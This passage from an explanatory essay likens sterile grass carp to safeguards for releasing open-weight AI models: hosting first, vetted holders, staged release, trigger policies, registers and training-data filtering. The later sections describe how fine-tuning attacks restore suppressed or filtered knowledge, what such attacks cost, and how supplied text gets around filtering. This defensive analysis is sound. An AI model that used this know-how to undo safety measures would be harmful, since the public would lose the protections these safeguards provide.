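A third safeguard is to release animals that cannot breed. Grass carp are large Asian fish that eat water weeds, and pond owners in the United States use them instead of herbicide. Fertile fish that escaped could establish a population and strip lakes of plants. Hatcheries therefore expose newly fertilised eggs to high pressure or a sudden temperature change, which makes the embryos keep three sets of chromosomes instead of two. These triploid fish grow and eat normally but almost never produce viable young.

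The treatment does not work on every egg, so producers test the blood of each fish. Federal inspectors then test 120 fish from each batch and reject the batch if any is fertile. If 1% of a batch were fertile, a sample of 120 would miss all the fertile fish 30% of the time, so most of the protection comes from the producers' own tests.

Sterility limits the harm from an escape but doesn't recover the escaped fish. A sterile, triploid carp can live for more than ten years and eat plants that people wanted to keep. The measure also fails if other people release fertile fish. Some American states allowed fertile grass carp, and in the early 2010s biologists found grass carp breeding in a river that flows into Lake Erie.

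### Hosting a model first, or never publishing it

The nearest equivalent of quarantine is to let people use a hosted model while keeping its weights private. This keeps full recall possible, as the Fable 5 suspension demonstrated, unless someone steals the weights. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are out. Waiting does little harm if the model turns out to be safe and avoids an irreversible mistake if it doesn't.

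The longer a developer waits before releasing a model's weights, the more it can learn from public use. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and each month of public use has a 50% chance of exposing it. If no flaw is found after two weeks, the chance that one exists is still about 7%. After three months, it is a little over 1%. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which on these invented figures would have been too short to learn much from users.

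A developer can't learn everything from hosting a model, because a user who sends questions to a server can't alter the model as freely as someone who has the file. The developer can learn more by attacking the model itself. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous tampering could make it. Zhang reports that it came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because other open-weight models already performed about as well.

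A delay of a few months is a moderate burden on researchers. They can study the model's answers immediately, but anyone who needs a local copy must wait. The larger danger to openness is that a developer keeps finding reasons to postpone. The developer could reassure users by committing to publish the model by a set date unless a specified danger emerges.

Withholding a model preserves recall best, because the developer can shut it down without affecting any customers. Zhang cites Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos publicly as an example. But outsiders can then do little to check the developer's claims about the model, and its benefits go only to those the developer selects. Withholding is hard to justify for a model that adds little to what people can already download. It makes more sense for one that poses a new and severe danger, even if a competitor catches up within months, as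 Z.ai did.

### Sharing weights with vetted holders

A developer can also give the weights to a limited number of people it trusts. Recall then depends on all of them keeping the file secure. If each holder has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of no leak in three years is 86% with 50 holders but only 5% with 1,000. Meta shared LLaMA this way, and the weights leaked within about a week.

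Restricting access therefore keeps recall possible only if a small group holds the model. Otherwise, it delays the point at which recall becomes impossible. A developer could give each holder a slightly different copy so it can trace leaks. This might deter careless sharing, but it would not retrieve a leaked file.

It is safer to let outside researchers examine the weights on the developer's own computers. They could study the model's internals without taking a copy, so the developer could still end their access. This arrangement suits audits better than everyday use. It also lets the developer choose its own critics and tends to exclude students, independent researchers and people in countries where the developer has no contacts. An outside body could choose the researchers instead.

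### Releasing a model in stages

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried that people would use the model to write misleading news or spam. It published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February, and larger ones in May and August. In August two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model the size of the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI published its largest version in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

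This approach kept the largest version recallable for nine more months, but it did not make the smaller ones recallable after their release. OpenAI also learned little from it about any danger that appeared only at full size, since people were using weaker models.

Developers now more often widen access to a single model in stages, from their own staff to selected testers and then to paying users. Casper and colleagues recommend such partial access before an open release, because it lets developers watch for unexpected uses and revise their safeguards. Developers can still recall the model during these stages, but not after they publish the weights.

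Staged access gives the public something to use in the meantime, so it restricts openness less than withholding the model completely. But it only helps if somebody is willing to stop between stages. A developer that has announced a release date and sees a competitor about to publish will find it hard to stop.

### Agreeing beforehand when to stop

A trigger is a test result or event that commits a developer to a specified action. Many AI companies have published policies with such triggers. Zhang describes these policies as if-then commitments, under which a developer might restrict a model to verified users after a dangerous result and withhold it from the public after a worse one. According to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), at least 12 companies had such frameworks by late 2025.

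Tse and colleagues argue that open-weight models need more cautious triggers than hosted ones. A company that hosts a model can use filters and account bans to reduce the remaining risk, but these are largely unavailable once the weights are public.

Deciding what to do with uncertain results is harder. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes build weapons of mass destruction. A rule that stops a release only when tests prove danger would allow such a model, while one that requires tests to rule out danger would block it.

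The lenient rule is easier to defend for a hosted model because the developer can reverse its decision. The strict rule protects recall better once weights are open, but it could prevent anyone from publishing a leading model. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, doubts that any amount of investment will soon produce tests that can show a system is safe. A reasonable compromise would be to apply the strict rule only to a few catastrophic dangers, and only for models clearly more capable than those already available for download.

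Any voluntary trigger is weak under commercial pressure. Zhang notes that government bodies recognise restricting open release as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear process for imposing it.

Triggers can also help after release. Platforms could agree in advance to remove a model within an hour of receiving a particular kind of evidence, just as California's agencies agreed on rules for seaweed. This would avoid delays caused by arguing over removal, but for a popular model it would usually reduce harm without keeping recall possible.

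### Registering holders and deployers

A register lists the people who hold a model's weights or the organisations that run it for others. Hosting platforms already let developers keep a basic register by requiring users to log in, share contact details and accept conditions before downloading. It misses anyone who gets the file from a friend or a re-upload.

If a register covers 80% of a model's 10,000 holders and 95% of those delete the model when asked, some 2,400 holders would still have it. A register can support recall when a developer has given the weights to 20 laboratories and knows all of them. For a model that anyone can download, a register mainly helps reduce harm, because the developer can use it to warn users of a flaw or tell regulators which companies depend on the model.

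Registering every downloader would do a lot of harm for that benefit. Some people, such as journalists working under a hostile government, have good reasons to use a model anonymously, and a thief or a police force could misuse the list. A register of companies that offer a large model to many customers would be less intrusive, because it would cover the services that matter most for suppression and leave out hobbyists.

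### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The measures described so far control who has the weights or how long the developer keeps them. A developer can also change what the weights contain, so that copies do less harm even if nobody can recall them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train models with little knowledge of biological weapons. They used a public collection of related but fairly harmless biology papers, and a matching set of test questions, in place of real weapons information.

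They had an AI model extract key terms from 24,453 of these papers, then searched the training data for documents with at least two of the terms. About 92% of documents had fewer than two and were kept. In the milder version of the filter, a small classifier reviewed some of the rest and restored those that seemed harmless. The stricter version discarded every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

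They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. On a version of the test that made it harder to guess answers from the wording of the choices, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall noticeably.

The more important test was whether someone could put the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of the kind of material they had removed, and the models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps. Earlier methods try to suppress knowledge a model has already learned, and attackers can usually undo them within a few hundred steps. Bengio and colleagues cite cases in which fewer than 100 examples were enough. Even harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly broke one of these earlier methods, circuit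 breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

The attack took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost under $200 at a rental price of $4 an hour for each chip. Obtaining the right text might be harder. The text collection and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble. That could stop an amateur, but a government could afford it, and only one capable group would have to succeed and publish the result.

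A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt, even if it never learned that information in training. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer with the question, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking helped to block this, but no combination of methods withstood further training and supplied text at the same time. Someone who can find the right passage can often read it without a model, which makes this weakness less serious. A trusted laboratory could also make use of this ability by giving a filtered model the documents it needs for vaccine research.

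### Later evidence on tamper resistance

Other evidence on filtering is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, in which filtering was ineffective, but note that developers rarely publish enough detail for a fair comparison. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. Boyi Wei and colleagues reported in 2025 that further training quickly restored some of the missing knowledge.

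Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow topics and for simple behaviours such as writing insults, which a model can pick up from almost any text. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, whose training data had been filtered to remove toxic material, and found that these models did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones.

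Hacking is a particularly difficult case because the same knowledge serves attackers and defenders. A filter strict enough to stop GLM-5.3 from writing exploits might also have made it a poor programmer. The original experiment was also small. Its models were much weaker than leading ones, and they answered questions rather than carrying out long tasks. The same protection might not hold in a model a hundred times larger, which might infer the missing facts from what the filter left in.

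Filtering restricts openness less than most of the other measures, because anyone can still download, study and adapt the model. But it also keeps knowledge from legitimate biologists, and the strict filter discarded more than 8% of all documents, many of them harmless. A better classifier could reduce that loss.

### Why a filtered model resembles a sterile fish

Filtering training data resembles sterilising carp because the safeguard is part of every copy and works without supervision. If somebody steals a hosted model's weights, the host's output filters no longer protect people, but the stolen copy still lacks the knowledge left out of its training. Both safeguards depend on thorough work before release, since a few fertile fish or overlooked documents could weaken them.

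The comparison fails because sterile carp eventually die out, while people can copy a filtered model as often as any other. A well-funded group may also be able to restore a model's missing knowledge, whereas a carp can't recover its fertility. Filtering therefore reduces the harm from copies that remain in use but does nothing to keep recall possible. If a developer filtered out biology and discovered after release that the model was dangerously good at hacking, the model would be as hard to recall as an unfiltered one.
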